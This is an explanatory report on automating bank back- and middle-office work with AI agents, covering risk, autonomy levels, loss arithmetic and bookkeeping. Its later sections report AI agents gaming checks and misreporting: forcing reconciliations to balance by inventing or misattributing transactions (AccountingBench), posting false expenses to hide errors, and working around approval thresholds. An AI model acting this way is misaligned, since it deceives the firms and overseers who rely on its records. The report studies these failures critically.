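# Unattended financial operations: what can go wrong when back-office processing and AI risk and pricing run without people

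## What the back and middle offices do, and what changes when they run unattended

Unattended financial operations are processes at banks, brokers and fund managers that act on live accounts or markets with no person approving or watching each action. Most of them belong to the back and middle offices. The back office settles trades, moves money, reconciles records and keeps the books. The middle office values positions, measures risk, enforces limits and manages collateral, independently of the traders, who make up the front office. Software has done much of this work for decades. Since about 2025, firms have also begun to automate the rest, where someone had to read an email or work out why two records of the same trade didn't match.

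Bankers classify most of what can go wrong here as operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from external events. Examples include a clerk typing an extra zero, a server going down and a thief forging a payment instruction. Model risk is the risk of loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or wrongly used. A sound pricing model for government bonds creates model risk when a desk applies it to thinly traded company debt, even if the code works correctly. The two risks overlap when software acts on a model's output without a person in between, because an error in the output can then lead directly to a wrong payment.

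### One trade, step by step

Suppose a bank's trading desk buys 200,000 shares at $50 each on a Monday, so it owes the seller $10 million. The trading system records the security, quantity, price, other party and settlement date when the trade is executed. A trade-support clerk used to compare these records with the traders' own lists before going home.

The next step is confirmation, in which both sides send each other the details of the trade and agree on them. A clerk in operations, who did not report to the head of trading, compared the seller's message with the bank's record. If the bank has recorded 200,000 shares and the seller 20,000, catching the mismatch at this stage costs least because no money has moved.

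The middle office then values the position. A product controller, the accountant who explains a desk's daily profit and loss, takes the closing price from a source the traders do not control. With the shares at $49, the desk has lost $200,000. A controller who saw a loss of $2 million would call to ask why, and such calls often uncover errors in quantity or price that had gone unnoticed earlier.

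Risk managers compare the desk's total holdings, including the new shares, with the desk's limits. Software has long blocked some orders before they leave the bank. For other orders, a risk officer read an end-of-day report and raised any breach with the desk.

Until a trade settles, each side risks the other failing. A clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller in most listed shares, therefore holds collateral from the bank. It makes a margin call, a demand for more collateral, when the bank's position loses value or its measured risk rises. A collateral analyst at the bank recalculated the amount before paying and disputed calls that looked wrong.

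Settlement is the exchange of shares for money. One employee prepared the payment and another released it. This is the clearest example of segregation of duties, the rule that whoever starts a transaction may not also approve, record and check it.

The next step is reconciliation, which means comparing two independent records of the same thing and explaining every difference. Here, the bank compares its ledger with the statements from its custodian and its cash account. Suppose the ledger shows the full trade, but the seller delivered only 190,000 shares and received $9.5 million. The statements then show 10,000 fewer shares and $500,000 more cash than the ledger. This is an exception, an item that automatic processing could not match or complete and that needs investigation. An analyst had to find out whether the missing shares were late, had been posted to another account, or were never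 coming.

Booking happens alongside these steps. On Monday the ledger gains an asset (the shares) and a debt of $10 million; at settlement the debt disappears and cash falls. Accountants reviewed the entries at the end of the day and again at the end of the month. Wrong entries stay in the ledger and are offset by new ones, called compensating entries.

Firms draw the line between the offices in different places. McKinsey's paper on investment banks, *Can agentic AI solve the “last-mile” automation challenge for CIB?*, puts confirmation matching in the middle office and collateral in the back. Wherever the line falls, nearly every check described above used a second person and a second record to verify the first. Automation usually keeps the second record, but it is much less certain that anything replaces the second person.

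That person was always an imperfect safeguard. Marco Argenti, chief information officer at Goldman Sachs, argued in American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* that people are the easiest part of a company to trick, and that their instincts weaken after lunch or late in a shift. He has a project to defend, but his point about fatigue is fair, and any comparison should include the errors tired clerks make as well as the software's.

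### Three kinds of automation

Fixed rules are the oldest kind of automation. For example, the system marks a trade as confirmed if the security, quantity, price and date all agree, and otherwise sends it to a queue. Robotic process automation extends the idea with scripts that click through screens as a clerk would. Rules typically fail on cases that their author did not foresee, and the failure is often visible because the item stops. A rule that is itself wrong is worse, because the software applies it to every item it processes. This is a common-cause fault, a single defect that makes many items, or several controls, fail together.

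Scripts also take a lot of work to maintain. BNY, a New York bank that holds securities for other institutions, faced thousands of payments a day with missing country codes, malformed addresses or garbled routing fields. The bank tried scripted bots, but its mix of mainframes and web screens kept breaking them, according to *The making of a frontier firm*, a case study by Microsoft, one of BNY's technology suppliers. Rachel Lewis, of BNY's operations division, recalled that staff were in effect doing two jobs, their own and maintaining the bots.

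Statistical and machine-learning models use past data instead of written rules to produce numbers, such as a price, the probability that two records describe the same payment, or an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose. They fail when current conditions no longer resemble that data. A risk model fitted to calm years will keep producing low figures in the first days of a crisis. Nothing in the output will show that they are wrong, and no item will go to a queue for review.

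An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans several steps and uses other software to carry them out. In the arrangement McKinsey describes, a planner agent breaks a job into steps, specialised agents fetch documents or extract data, and a critic agent checks the result before it moves on. Such a system can handle free text and unusual cases that scripts can't, but its failures are also more unusual. A later McKinsey report, summarised in Infobae's *Los bancos reducen el trabajo manual con agentes de IA* (2026), lists misread rules, invented test results and attempts to take wrong actions in live systems.

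Agents also vary from run to run, unlike scripted bots, which repeat the same steps exactly. Cognizant's *Scaling AI in banking*, a supplier's article, warns that small uncertainties compound when several agents work together. If each step is right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, a ten-step job is right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A critic agent improves on that only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the agents it checks, and two agents built on the same language model may well miss the same errors.

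In practice, banks combine the three. Argenti says that in Goldman's trade accounting, rules handle the great majority of items and agents take the rest. He said that with hundreds of millions of transactions a day, even 1% falling outside the rules would leave thousands of exceptions, though 1% of 100 million is a million. The agents therefore get the hardest items in very large numbers, and a success rate measured on ordinary trades is a poor guide to how they will perform. But much back-office output has a right answer that a program can look up, which is not true of most things people ask of language models. For example, Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker that ordinary software can compare a settlement amount extracted by an agent with the ledger entry.

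### What banks run in late 2026

BNY has disclosed the most. Its "digital employees" are bundles of agents that run autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Each has a login and a human manager. Robin Vince, the chief executive, told analysts in October 2025 that the bank had more than 100 of them on work such as payment validation and code repair, according to American Banker's *BNY moves quickly to adopt AI solutions, platforms*. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reported 134 in February, and Microsoft's case study reports nearly 140. ПРАЙМ's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report, gives about 400 AI agents in October. Since one digital employee contains several agents, the number of digital employees may not have tripled.

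These digital employees may do less on their own than the name suggests. The bank's first one for payments reads the address on a cross-border payment, queries a mapping service to find out which "York" it refers to, validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. Another handles clients' questions about late transfers by pulling records from several systems and drafting a reply, which waits for a human manager. Microsoft reports that validations which took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and that open payment investigations fell by nearly 80%. These figures measure speed and backlog, not the share of repairs that were wrong or the share of wrong ones that the reviewers caught.

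In a BNY pilot described in PYMNTS's *BNY and Microsoft Let AI Agents Haggle Over Treasurys*, AI agents on both sides of a US Treasury bill trade negotiated the price within predefined limits, while a protocol recorded their messages, the control checks and the human decisions. Such limits protect a bank best when they are hard limits, meaning fixed caps enforced outside the AI system that block an action whatever the system decides.

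Early in 2026, Argenti described Goldman's agents for trade accounting and client onboarding, developed with the AI company Anthropic, as still "in the early stages." OODA Loop's *Goldman Sachs is tapping Anthropic’s AI model to automate accounting, compliance roles* adds that he expected a launch "soon" but gave no date, so this evidence does not show that the agents are in operation. JPMorgan does use agents for back-office work, according to Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*. Its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, told an interviewer that in 2026 the bank would have agents able to run for an hour or two (Quartz, 2026). Another JPMorgan executive, quoted in TheStreet's *JPMorgan executive says only regulation is keeping AI in check* (2026), wants a person in the loop until an agent has earned trust.

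At UBS, the approval comes earlier in the process. Once a financial adviser has approved a transaction, agents can execute the trade and the money transfer, the bank's head of AI product told Reuters in remarks relayed by Almazora (2026) in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. A misdirected transfer could therefore occur after the last human check. Commerzbank is more conservative, and its chief credit risk officer insists in ANI's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%* that all judgments remain with staff.

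Suppliers describe more ambitious automation. Smartstream, which sells reconciliation software, announced in June 2026 that its agents could investigate exceptions and write to counterparties in an "autonomous" mode, with an option to require human approval for riskier decisions. It claims that pilots cut the time per exception from 14 minutes to 30 seconds, and that large clients project 50–70% automation in the first year. The first figure again measures speed, and the second is a forecast. PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic’s Claude to Work* (2026) reports another forecast about speed: the supplier FIS and Amalgamated Bank project that their agent will cut the time for money-laundering investigations by about 98%. The article also says that Barclays puts about 120,000 client emails a day through Anthropic's model Claude, which shows the scale of use but not whether any of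 the output is used without review. Other suppliers sell agents that sit on top of banks' old core systems.

In the banks' own statements, software mostly prepares work and a person releases it, so little of it is unattended by the strict definition. *How to unchain your agent*, by Evident, a firm that tracks AI in banking, similarly concludes that banks will have to keep agents to limited, low-risk tasks until they have controls made for agents.

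The human release may still become less thorough, even if nobody decides to abolish it. Argenti expects the same group of people to handle five to ten times as many cases. With ten times as many, a reviewer who had six minutes for each case would have 36 seconds. Standard Chartered expects to cut more than 15% of its back-office roles over four years because of AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Hiring Dilemma*. Some of those roles belong to the people who know how to repair a failed trade by hand.

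### The disappearing end of the day

Longer hours tend to have the same effect. For most of these offices' history, markets closed in the afternoon, payment systems closed in the evening, and computers processed the day's transactions overnight. The pause had benefits that nobody had to plan. With no new transactions arriving, staff could compare two ledgers as of the same moment, so a difference meant an error rather than a payment in transit. They could correct errors before the next step used the data. Engineers could install new software, test it on the closed day's data, and restore the old version by morning if it failed.

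Instant payments have already removed the pause for part of the money. In July 2023 the US Federal Reserve opened FedNow, which moves money between banks within seconds at any hour. European Union law has required euro-area banks to receive instant euro payments since January 2025 and to send them since October 2025, with ten seconds allowed for each payment. Larger corporate sums are also moving towards round-the-clock transfer. In August 2026 Wells Fargo announced plans for tokenised deposits (bank deposits recorded on a blockchain) that companies could transfer at any time, according to *BNY-Figment Tie-Up to Enhance Digital Asset Custody & Staking*, from the investor newsletter Zacks.

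Securities also settle faster than they used to. In May 2024, the United States cut the standard settlement time for shares from two business days after the trade to one, and the European Union, the United Kingdom and Switzerland are due to make the same change in October 2027. Under the old American cycle, the shares bought on Monday would have settled on Wednesday, leaving all of Tuesday to resolve a disputed quantity. Now they settle on Tuesday, so the dispute has to be resolved on Monday evening or overnight.

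Share trading is also moving towards 24 hours a day, though more slowly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved a new exchange, 24X, in November 2024 with a plan for 23 hours of trading on weekdays. 24X opened in October 2025 with daytime hours only, because overnight trading had to wait for the industry's shared price feeds and clearing to extend their hours. Nasdaq applied in December 2025 for a 23-hour weekday schedule and aimed to start in the second half of 2026. Its proposal leaves only one hour each evening for maintenance, testing and processing trades.

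Losing the scheduled close matters most because it lengthens the exposure window, the time from the first wrong action until the process is stopped. Suppose a payment process develops a fault at 8 p.m. on a Friday and sends one wrong payment a minute. It will send 60 if the system closes for the weekend at 9 p.m., but 3,600 if it runs until someone checks it at 8 a.m. on Monday. Repairs also become harder, because engineers have to install corrections while transactions are in progress, with some starting under the old version and finishing under the new one.

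Human approval is also harder to maintain when work runs around the clock. BNY's digital employees work 24 hours a day, but a draft reply written at 2 a.m. still waits for a manager. The delay does little harm when the draft is a letter to a client. An instant payment, however, must be completed within ten seconds, so a bank that wants a person to approve each one has to hold it before it enters the payment system or give up the approval.

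## Choosing which steps may run without a person

Before a firm lets a process run overnight, it has to divide the process into single actions, because mistakes in different actions have very different consequences. Payment processing, for example, includes looking up a missing country code, changing a supplier's account number and releasing the money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) similarly distinguishes a wrong trading signal, which does not necessarily move any assets, from a payment instruction, which changes rights and obligations.

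### Four questions to ask of each step

Four questions sort most steps:

1. Can the firm reverse the action, at what cost, and until when?
2. How fast does the loss grow while the error continues?
3. How soon would the error show?
4. Can one defect hit many items at once?

The answers should be in hours, dollars and numbers of items wherever possible. They also have to be read together, because being able to reverse an action helps little if the error shows up after the deadline for reversing it.

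The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists reversibility and tolerance of error among the factors that determine how much harm an agent can do. It also describes how Dayos, a software company, decided which internal IT requests to give an agent by scoring each type on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, now run without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the last 10%, which include security changes. A reviewer audits a sample of the first group every two weeks. That is probably often enough for password resets, but the same schedule could leave an error in a payment process running for 14 days. A bank also has to consider how fast a loss would grow and how soon someone would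 notice it, which Dayos did not score.

The next problem is how to combine the answers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, but a single 3 puts it in the highest risk tier, so low scores elsewhere can't offset a severe risk. This is sensible, since good logging doesn't make an irreversible payment reversible. But full authority to execute transactions also scores 3, so the rule puts a capped payment to a known supplier in the same tier as an uncapped one to a stranger.

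A second pass helps to separate them. The firm starts from the worst answer, looks for a control that would change it, and asks the four questions again. AI guidelines proposed by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, would similarly have firms rate each use of AI before and after controls, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*.

### Five steps and a verdict on each

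The table gives the answers before any new controls.

| Step | Reversible? | Growth of loss | When an error shows | One defect, many items? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a trade | Yes, until settlement | Slow at first | At once if a true match is missed; at settlement or later if a match is false | Yes, through a loose rule |
| Releasing a payment | Rarely without the recipient's help | Immediate, up to the full amount | Often when someone complains | Yes, through a bad file or duplicate run |
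| Posting a journal entry | Yes, with a compensating entry | Slow, until someone relies on the figure | Sometimes not until month-end | Yes, through a wrong template |
| Quoting a price | Only until a customer accepts | Seconds to minutes | Quickly, if software watches trades and positions | Yes, through a bad price feed |
| Liquidating a client | Only by buying back at a new price | Minutes to hours, whether the firm acts or waits | When the client objects | Yes, and the sales can push prices down further |

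Matching can run without a person. If the rule fails to match two records that agree, the item goes to a queue and an analyst spends some time on it. A false match is worse because nobody looks at it again, so the firm needs an independent comparison before settlement, while it can still correct the trade. An AI agent may suggest why two records differ, but a person should approve any change to the records, because the agent could otherwise clear the exception by altering them to agree.

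Routine payments to recipients the bank has already verified can run without a person, under hard limits on each payment and on the total per hour. A person should release payments to new recipients, payments to changed account details and unusually large sums. The hourly limit matters because, as Deloitte warns, a group of agents could in effect learn to work around approval thresholds while each step still complied with policy. For example, ten payments of $9,000 would each pass a $10,000 limit on single payments, even though they total $90,000.

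A wrong journal entry can sit in the ledger for weeks while treasurers and regulators rely on the total, so journal entries may not be the safest of the five steps, even though accountants can always offset them. Software can post entries without a person's review if it derives them from a settled trade or a bank statement and a daily reconciliation checks them against that outside record. An accountant should review estimates, write-offs and entries with no outside record before they are posted.

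No person can approve every quote in a fast market, so quoting there has to run unattended or not at all. If shares are worth $50 and the model offers them at $49, buyers will take the offer immediately, but an offer at $51 would attract nobody. Customers therefore trade on the errors that cost the firm money, so the average error across all quotes understates the loss. Quoting can run unattended for assets that have an independent price to check against, and a trader should quote the rest. Unattended quoting also needs hard limits on price, size and total position, because losses can build quickly. In 2012, faulty automated orders cost Knight Capital, an American broker, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

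Liquidation means selling a client's holdings after the client fails to meet a margin call. It is the hardest of the five to judge because waiting is dangerous too. Software should calculate the shortfall, warn the client and, if two independent prices agree, sell small amounts of easily traded holdings. A person should decide on large or hard-to-sell positions and step in whenever many accounts breach their limits at once, because the cause could be a real crash or one bad price.

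### What an unattended night can cost

A rough estimate turns the four questions into money:

expected loss = error rate × items per hour × loss per error × hours until stopped

The last term is the exposure window. Suppose a process handles 5,000 items an hour, makes one error per 10,000 items and loses $20,000 on each error. It averages one error every two hours, so its expected loss is $10,000 an hour. That comes to $100,000 over a ten-hour night and $640,000 over the 64 hours from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday.

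These errors are scattered. If they are independent, the firm should expect about five a night, and it will see more than 15 on fewer than one night in 10,000. It can budget for such losses as a routine expense.

Now suppose a software update swaps two account fields and causes errors in 5% of items. This common-cause fault produces 250 errors an hour and costs $5 million an hour, or $50 million overnight.

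Average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk in this case. Suppose the fault strikes on one night in 1,000. Over that period the process handles 50 million items and makes about 5,000 scattered errors, plus another 2,500 on the bad night. Its average accuracy falls from 99.99% to 99.985%, and a dashboard that rounds to one decimal place would show 100.0% either way. A trial may also miss the fault, because if the chance is one in 1,000 each night, there is a 78% chance that it won't occur in 250 nights of testing.

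The estimate is crude because it treats every error as equally costly and ignores money that the firm recovers. Real losses can also speed up, for example when the market moves against a wrong position, or stop when an account runs out of cash. The firm can still use the formula to work out how quickly it must stop a fault. If it can bear a loss of $2 million in one night and a common-cause fault would cost $5 million an hour, the process has to stop within 24 minutes. If the person on call needs an hour to stop it, the firm can install an automatic stop or slow the process to 2,000 items an hour, so that the same fault costs $2 million in that hour.

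### How often people get it wrong

A fair comparison needs the manual process's error rate, which firms seldom publish. The closest public figures are for settlement fails, which are trades that do not settle on the due date. Clearstream, a securities depository, reported fails on 5.18% of about 114.6 million instructions, or 3.60% by value. Missing securities accounted for 4.74 percentage points of the 5.18%, and missing cash for the other 0.44.

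Trades can fail for reasons other than clerical mistakes, so the one-in-20 fail rate doesn't measure how often clerks make them. A seller may have no shares to deliver because somebody else failed to deliver them first. PostTrade 360's *ESMA sets out advice on CSDR settlement discipline scope* lists causes unrelated to either party, including outages and cyberattacks at the depository, closed payment systems and trading suspensions. A fail usually causes a delay, not a loss of the whole amount. The figures show that the existing process, including its people and software, often misses its deadlines, but they don't identify who or what is to blame.

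A firm therefore has to measure its own clerks' mistakes. It can take a random sample of finished items, have someone who has not seen the first results redo them, and record the number of mistakes and the cost of each. The sample should include night shifts and busy days, with the same mix of easy and hard items that the software will receive.

Automation may well be cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that clerks make one error per 1,000 items, ten times the software's ordinary rate. At 50,000 items a night, their errors would cost $1 million, against $100,000 for the software. The saving of $900,000 a night would pay for a $50 million fault about once every 56 nights, so if such faults are rarer than that, the software is cheaper on average. But a firm that would go bankrupt after losing $50 million in one night cannot rely on the average alone. Clerks can also repeat the same error, because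 of a wrong spreadsheet or a bad instruction from a manager, though they usually work slowly enough for someone to notice.

### When a slower human step adds risk

Waiting for a person is safe only if nothing gets worse in the meantime. Suppose a client has borrowed $8 million against shares worth $10 million, and the shares lose $500,000 in value every hour. After four hours, the shares are worth only as much as the loan. If a risk officer takes five hours to approve a sale, they are worth $500,000 less than the loan, even if selling is the right decision.

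Unsettled trades carry a milder version of the same risk. Europe's move to next-day settlement in October 2027 is expected to lower counterparty risk, the risk that the other side fails, according to Eurofi's *Post-trade process efficiency* (2026). The European Union's securities regulator, ESMA, considers automation and standardisation essential for that move, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes statement on T+1 preparations* (2026).

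Queues add to the delay. If a firm processes 5,000 items an hour, 1% need review and each review takes six minutes, it needs five reviewers. With only two on the night shift, the backlog grows by 30 items an hour and reaches 300 by the end of a ten-hour night. The reviewers can catch up only by rushing. Deloitte argues that having a person at every step can defeat the purpose of using agents, and that high volumes encourage staff to approve items without properly examining them. The arithmetic supports this argument, though Deloitte has an interest in making it because it advises banks on adopting AI.

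People can also make a good result worse. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of information so complex that a user's intervention introduces errors the agent would have avoided. A bank can test whether this applies to a particular process by comparing the agent's proposals with the final decisions after staff have changed them.

The right default when nobody answers also depends on the step. IMDA recommends that systems refuse an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable. This works for a large payment to a new recipient, where refusing usually just causes a delay. For a client whose collateral is losing value, refusing to act is risky too, so the firm should agree in advance on a small sale the software may make. In general, firms can give software more freedom to withdraw a quote or pause a payment than to take on a new position,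 provided the pause doesn't cause other payments to fail.

### From advice to full independence

Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy, from a system that only gives advice to one that acts alone, and name each after the user's role. For example, if a cross-border payment has an incomplete address, the clerk at the lowest level is an operator, who repairs the address and asks the agent for suggestions. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over at any point. A consultant lets the agent plan and carry out the repair but gives advice along the way. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or reaches an action that needs permission. At the highest level, the clerk is an observer, who can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

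*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes this scale alongside another, in which the "consultant" is the AI and takes part only when a person calls on it. Two managers who agree on "consultant level" could therefore have opposite arrangements in mind. It is safer to list the actions the software may complete before anyone sees them.

A process can be unattended well short of full autonomy. If an approver sees only payments above $50,000, every smaller payment already runs without a person. *Defining AI Agents* also repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Gong reports that in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, Britain's conduct regulator, 55% of AI uses at the financial firms surveyed involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

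Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A bank can require even an excellent agent to ask before every action, or let a mediocre one run all night if it only reads records and drafts notes. The approver level's weak point is that someone must decide which actions are serious enough to need permission. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not do this reliably, so a bank should use fixed rules outside the agent to decide.

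A white paper that MAS published with financial and payments companies in July 2026 takes this approach. PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* names HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa among the eight companies involved. The framework, called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), checks each proposed action against the institution's rules before execution. The action can then be denied, escalated, executed automatically or observed, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. The same agent can therefore pay a regular supplier on its own but need a person's approval to pay a new one. SAFR is a proposal and, as Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes, not regulatory guidance.

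### Evidence for moving a step up or down

Feng and colleagues propose a test to find the least human involvement an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate. The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short, testers repeat the tasks with more and more human involvement until it passes. For a bank this is only a starting point, because a success rate is an average and can hide the common-cause fault described above.

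Before a bank lets a step run without a person, it should test the step on its own live items while staff still release each one. The error rate should be no higher than the clerks' on the same mix of items, and showing a rate as low as one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of cases. The bank should also measure how long it takes to stop the process, in a drill held at night with the people who would be on call. It must be able to bear the estimated loss if a single fault causes errors in many items during that time. Even then, it makes sense to remove staff release for one type of item at a time, such as small payments to long-standing suppliers.

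Records of human review are useful but ambiguous. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long their reviews take. If reviewers change one item in 1,000, the agent may be very good, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. A bank can find out which by having someone else recheck a sample of the approved items. Until then, a low rejection rate is a poor reason to remove the reviewers.

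A step should lose its autonomy much faster than it gains it. Feng and colleagues would cancel an agent's certificate of autonomy when its model, tools or working environment changes, and Liu and colleagues call for a new assessment after such changes. A bank should also withdraw a step's autonomy when it meets a new payment format, a market outside the range of the test data, a rise in corrections, a near miss or a night when the person on call cannot be reached. The duty manager should be able to restore human approval immediately, without first proving that the software is at fault. This works only if the bank keeps enough trained staff to do the approving.

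## Keeping the books right: how errors enter, hide and accumulate

In double-entry bookkeeping, every entry has two sides. When a client pays a bill, cash goes up and receivables (the money clients owe) go down by the same amount. If the two sides differ, the ledger's totals stop agreeing, which exposes the error. This check doesn't catch an entry that balances but is wrong. Each month starts from the previous month's closing balances, so a wrong entry affects every later month until someone finds it and posts a correcting entry.

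### A duplicate receipt and the entry that hides it

Suppose a fund manager bills a client $1,240 a month. The client owes for September and October, so receivables are $2,480, and the manager has $50,000 in the bank. The client then pays the September bill. The AI agent that keeps the ledger finds the payment in both a bank file and a payment processor file, and records it twice.

The ledger now shows $52,480 in cash, but the bank statement shows $51,240. At the end of the month the agent has to explain the difference. It looks for a missing payment and finds none, so it books $1,240 as a miscellaneous expense. This reduces cash in the ledger by the same amount, so the reconciliation no longer shows a difference.

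| | Correct books | After the duplicate | After the false expense | After the right correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash in the ledger | $51,240 | $52,480 | $51,240 | $51,240 |
| Cash at the bank | $51,240 | $51,240 | $51,240 | $51,240 |
| Difference | $0 | $1,240 | $0 | $0 |
| Receivables | $1,240 | $0 | $0 | $1,240 |
| Miscellaneous expense | $0 | $0 | $1,240 | $0 |

The right correction is to reverse the second receipt, which takes $1,240 out of cash and adds it back to receivables. The last two columns have the same cash and a difference of zero, so a bank reconciliation can't distinguish them. But with the false expense, receivables and profit are each $1,240 too low. The client appears to owe nothing, so nobody asks the client to pay the October bill.

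The error then carries forward. In November the manager sends a new bill, and the client pays October's without a reminder. The ledger has no unpaid October bill, so the agent applies the money to November's. From then on the client appears to owe one month less than it does. At the end of the year, accountants add the year's profit to retained earnings (the running total of past profits) and reset every expense account to zero. Anyone who reviews the new year's expenses will find nothing wrong, but receivables will still be $1,240 short.

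The balancing entry also removes the difference, whose size is a clue to the error. Someone who searched the ledger for $1,240 would quickly have found two identical receipts. If the agent had also missed a $35 bank fee, the difference would have been $1,275, which matches no transaction. An agent that explains only the total can therefore hide two errors in one entry. If the same duplicate occurred once a week, the firm would lose track of $64,480 in a year, even though all twelve monthly reconciliations showed no difference.

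### When one system writes both the record and the explanation

A reconciliation is useful because it can fail to balance. Suppose 10% of months contain an error, and an independent reconciliation catches 90% of them and never raises a false alarm. When it shows a zero difference, the chance that the month contains an error falls from 10% to about 1%. If the agent instead posts a balancing entry whenever it can't explain a difference, every month shows zero and the chance of an error stays at 10%, so a zero is no longer evidence that the books are right.

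The bank statement is still an outside record in this case, but the agent controls the ledger and also decides what counts as an explanation, so it can always change the ledger to fit its explanation. Segregation of duties exists to prevent this among people. The clerk who records receipts normally doesn't reconcile the bank account, partly because a clerk who did both could hide a theft with the same false expense.

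Current products make it easy to combine the two jobs. According to Anthropic's *Reconcile transactions across your accounts*, users of its Cowork tool can ask for a reconciliation report, the correcting journal entries, or both. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a suite for the month-end close in which one agent prepares journal entries, another matches invoices between companies in the same group, and another reviews account balances for completeness. Using separate agents helps only if the reviewing agent gets its evidence from somewhere other than the preparing agent's notes. Two agents may also miss the same kinds of error, which matters most when they approve payments.

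Forcing an account to balance tends to push errors into accounts that nobody checks. Cash can be checked against a bank statement and shares against a custodian's statement, but no outside party sends a statement of miscellaneous expenses. An agent that has to make cash agree will usually find it easiest to post the difference to an account of that kind. A firm that reconciles only its cash can therefore have a cash balance that matches the bank statement while errors build up in other accounts.

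### How wrong entries get in

Some errors come from poor copying. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025) lists dropped rows, transposed digits and missing minus signs among the faults that appear when language models turn bank statements into tables. These are the easiest to catch because the table's total no longer matches the statement's.

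Agents also make memory errors on long tasks. *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) examined the notes that agents kept while working on accounting problems. Omitted transactions were the most common error, but agents also duplicated and invented transactions. One set of notes contained a payment labelled "sandwich", although the word appeared nowhere in the conversation and no real transaction had that payer and amount. The same notes listed another transaction twice, as in the $1,240 example.

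An entry with the right account and amount can still cite the wrong documents. *FinBalance* (2026) gives models a bundle of source documents, including irrelevant ones, and asks for journal entries and a balance sheet. Ordinary software calculates the correct answers from fixed rules. In one part of the test, 52% of the entries with the correct account and amount cited the wrong documents. Instructions to cite carefully changed that rate by only 1.4 percentage points. In the case of the duplicate receipt, an agent could attach a real but unrelated document to the false expense and make it look properly supported.

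*FinBalance* also recalculated the balance sheet from each model's own entries. Sometimes a model had made the right entries but added them up incorrectly, so its balance sheet was wrong. Firms can avoid that error by having the ledger software calculate the totals.

As models improve, mistakes of understanding make up a larger share of their remaining errors. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested 20 agents on building financial spreadsheets. Among the 12 Claude and GPT agents, which it classes as the frontier group, 85% of the wrong attempts came from misreading or poor professional judgment and only 13% from faults in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the other eight agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. One kind of misreading was paying a full month's salary twice a month. A payroll entry like that would still balance, and if the firm made the payments, it would match the bank statement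 too. Only a comparison with the employment contract would reveal the mistake.

The same payment can also belong in different accounts at different firms. A taxi fare on a company card may be a travel expense at one and a direct cost of serving customers at another. Digits' *Beyond the Hype* argues that general models struggle to imitate the habits of individual accountants. Digits sells a competing system, but the claim is plausible, and it means that an agent needs each firm's own rules.

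### A year of real books

The best-known attempt to measure how such errors build up is AccountingBench, which Penrose, a group of AI researchers in New York, released in July 2025. Penrose gave language models a year of bank, card, payroll and payment-processing data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, and asked them to close the books month by month. Each model had to work from the balances it had produced in earlier months, and Penrose compared those balances with the work of human accountants.

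Penrose's builder wrote in a Hacker News post, mirrored by frontpage, that Claude 4 and Grok 4 came within 1% of the accountants' figures in the first month. By the later months, balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars, according to the results that Public Accountant quotes. Models recorded transactions before they had correctly interpreted the source data, had difficulty fixing the entries afterwards, and eventually stopped attempting corrections.

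Steady monthly errors wouldn't quite account for this. A balance that drifted by 1% in the same direction every month would be about 13% off after a year (1.01¹² = 1.127). If the errors were random, many would cancel. Since the first month's errors were typically below 1%, later months must have added more error than the first. This fits Penrose's explanation that old mistakes led the models to make new ones.

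A prompt that shanktt (2025) posted on GitHub that July closely matches the test's set-up and shows how hard the test's designers tried to prevent forced balances. It tells the model to link every journal entry to a source transaction, justify its choice of accounts, and post nothing until the end of the close. It bans adjustment entries meant to make an account reconcile, which it calls accounting fraud. It also explains how to reconcile an account properly, from checking the opening balance to explaining each item that appears on only one side.

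Penrose's account, which commenters quote in another thread on frontpage, says the models forced balances anyway, passing the reconciliation checks by inventing transactions or pulling in unrelated ones. One commenter noticed that a few models gave up instead, and would have preferred to employ those. An unfinished close is a nuisance, but the accountant who takes over at least knows there is a problem.

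The design of the task may have encouraged the forcing. In shanktt's prompt, the model keeps the ledger and submits the reconciliation reports, and the software won't let it finish until every checklist item passes. A model that can't find the cause of a difference has no approved way to report that, so it can only keep searching, abandon the job or make up an explanation.

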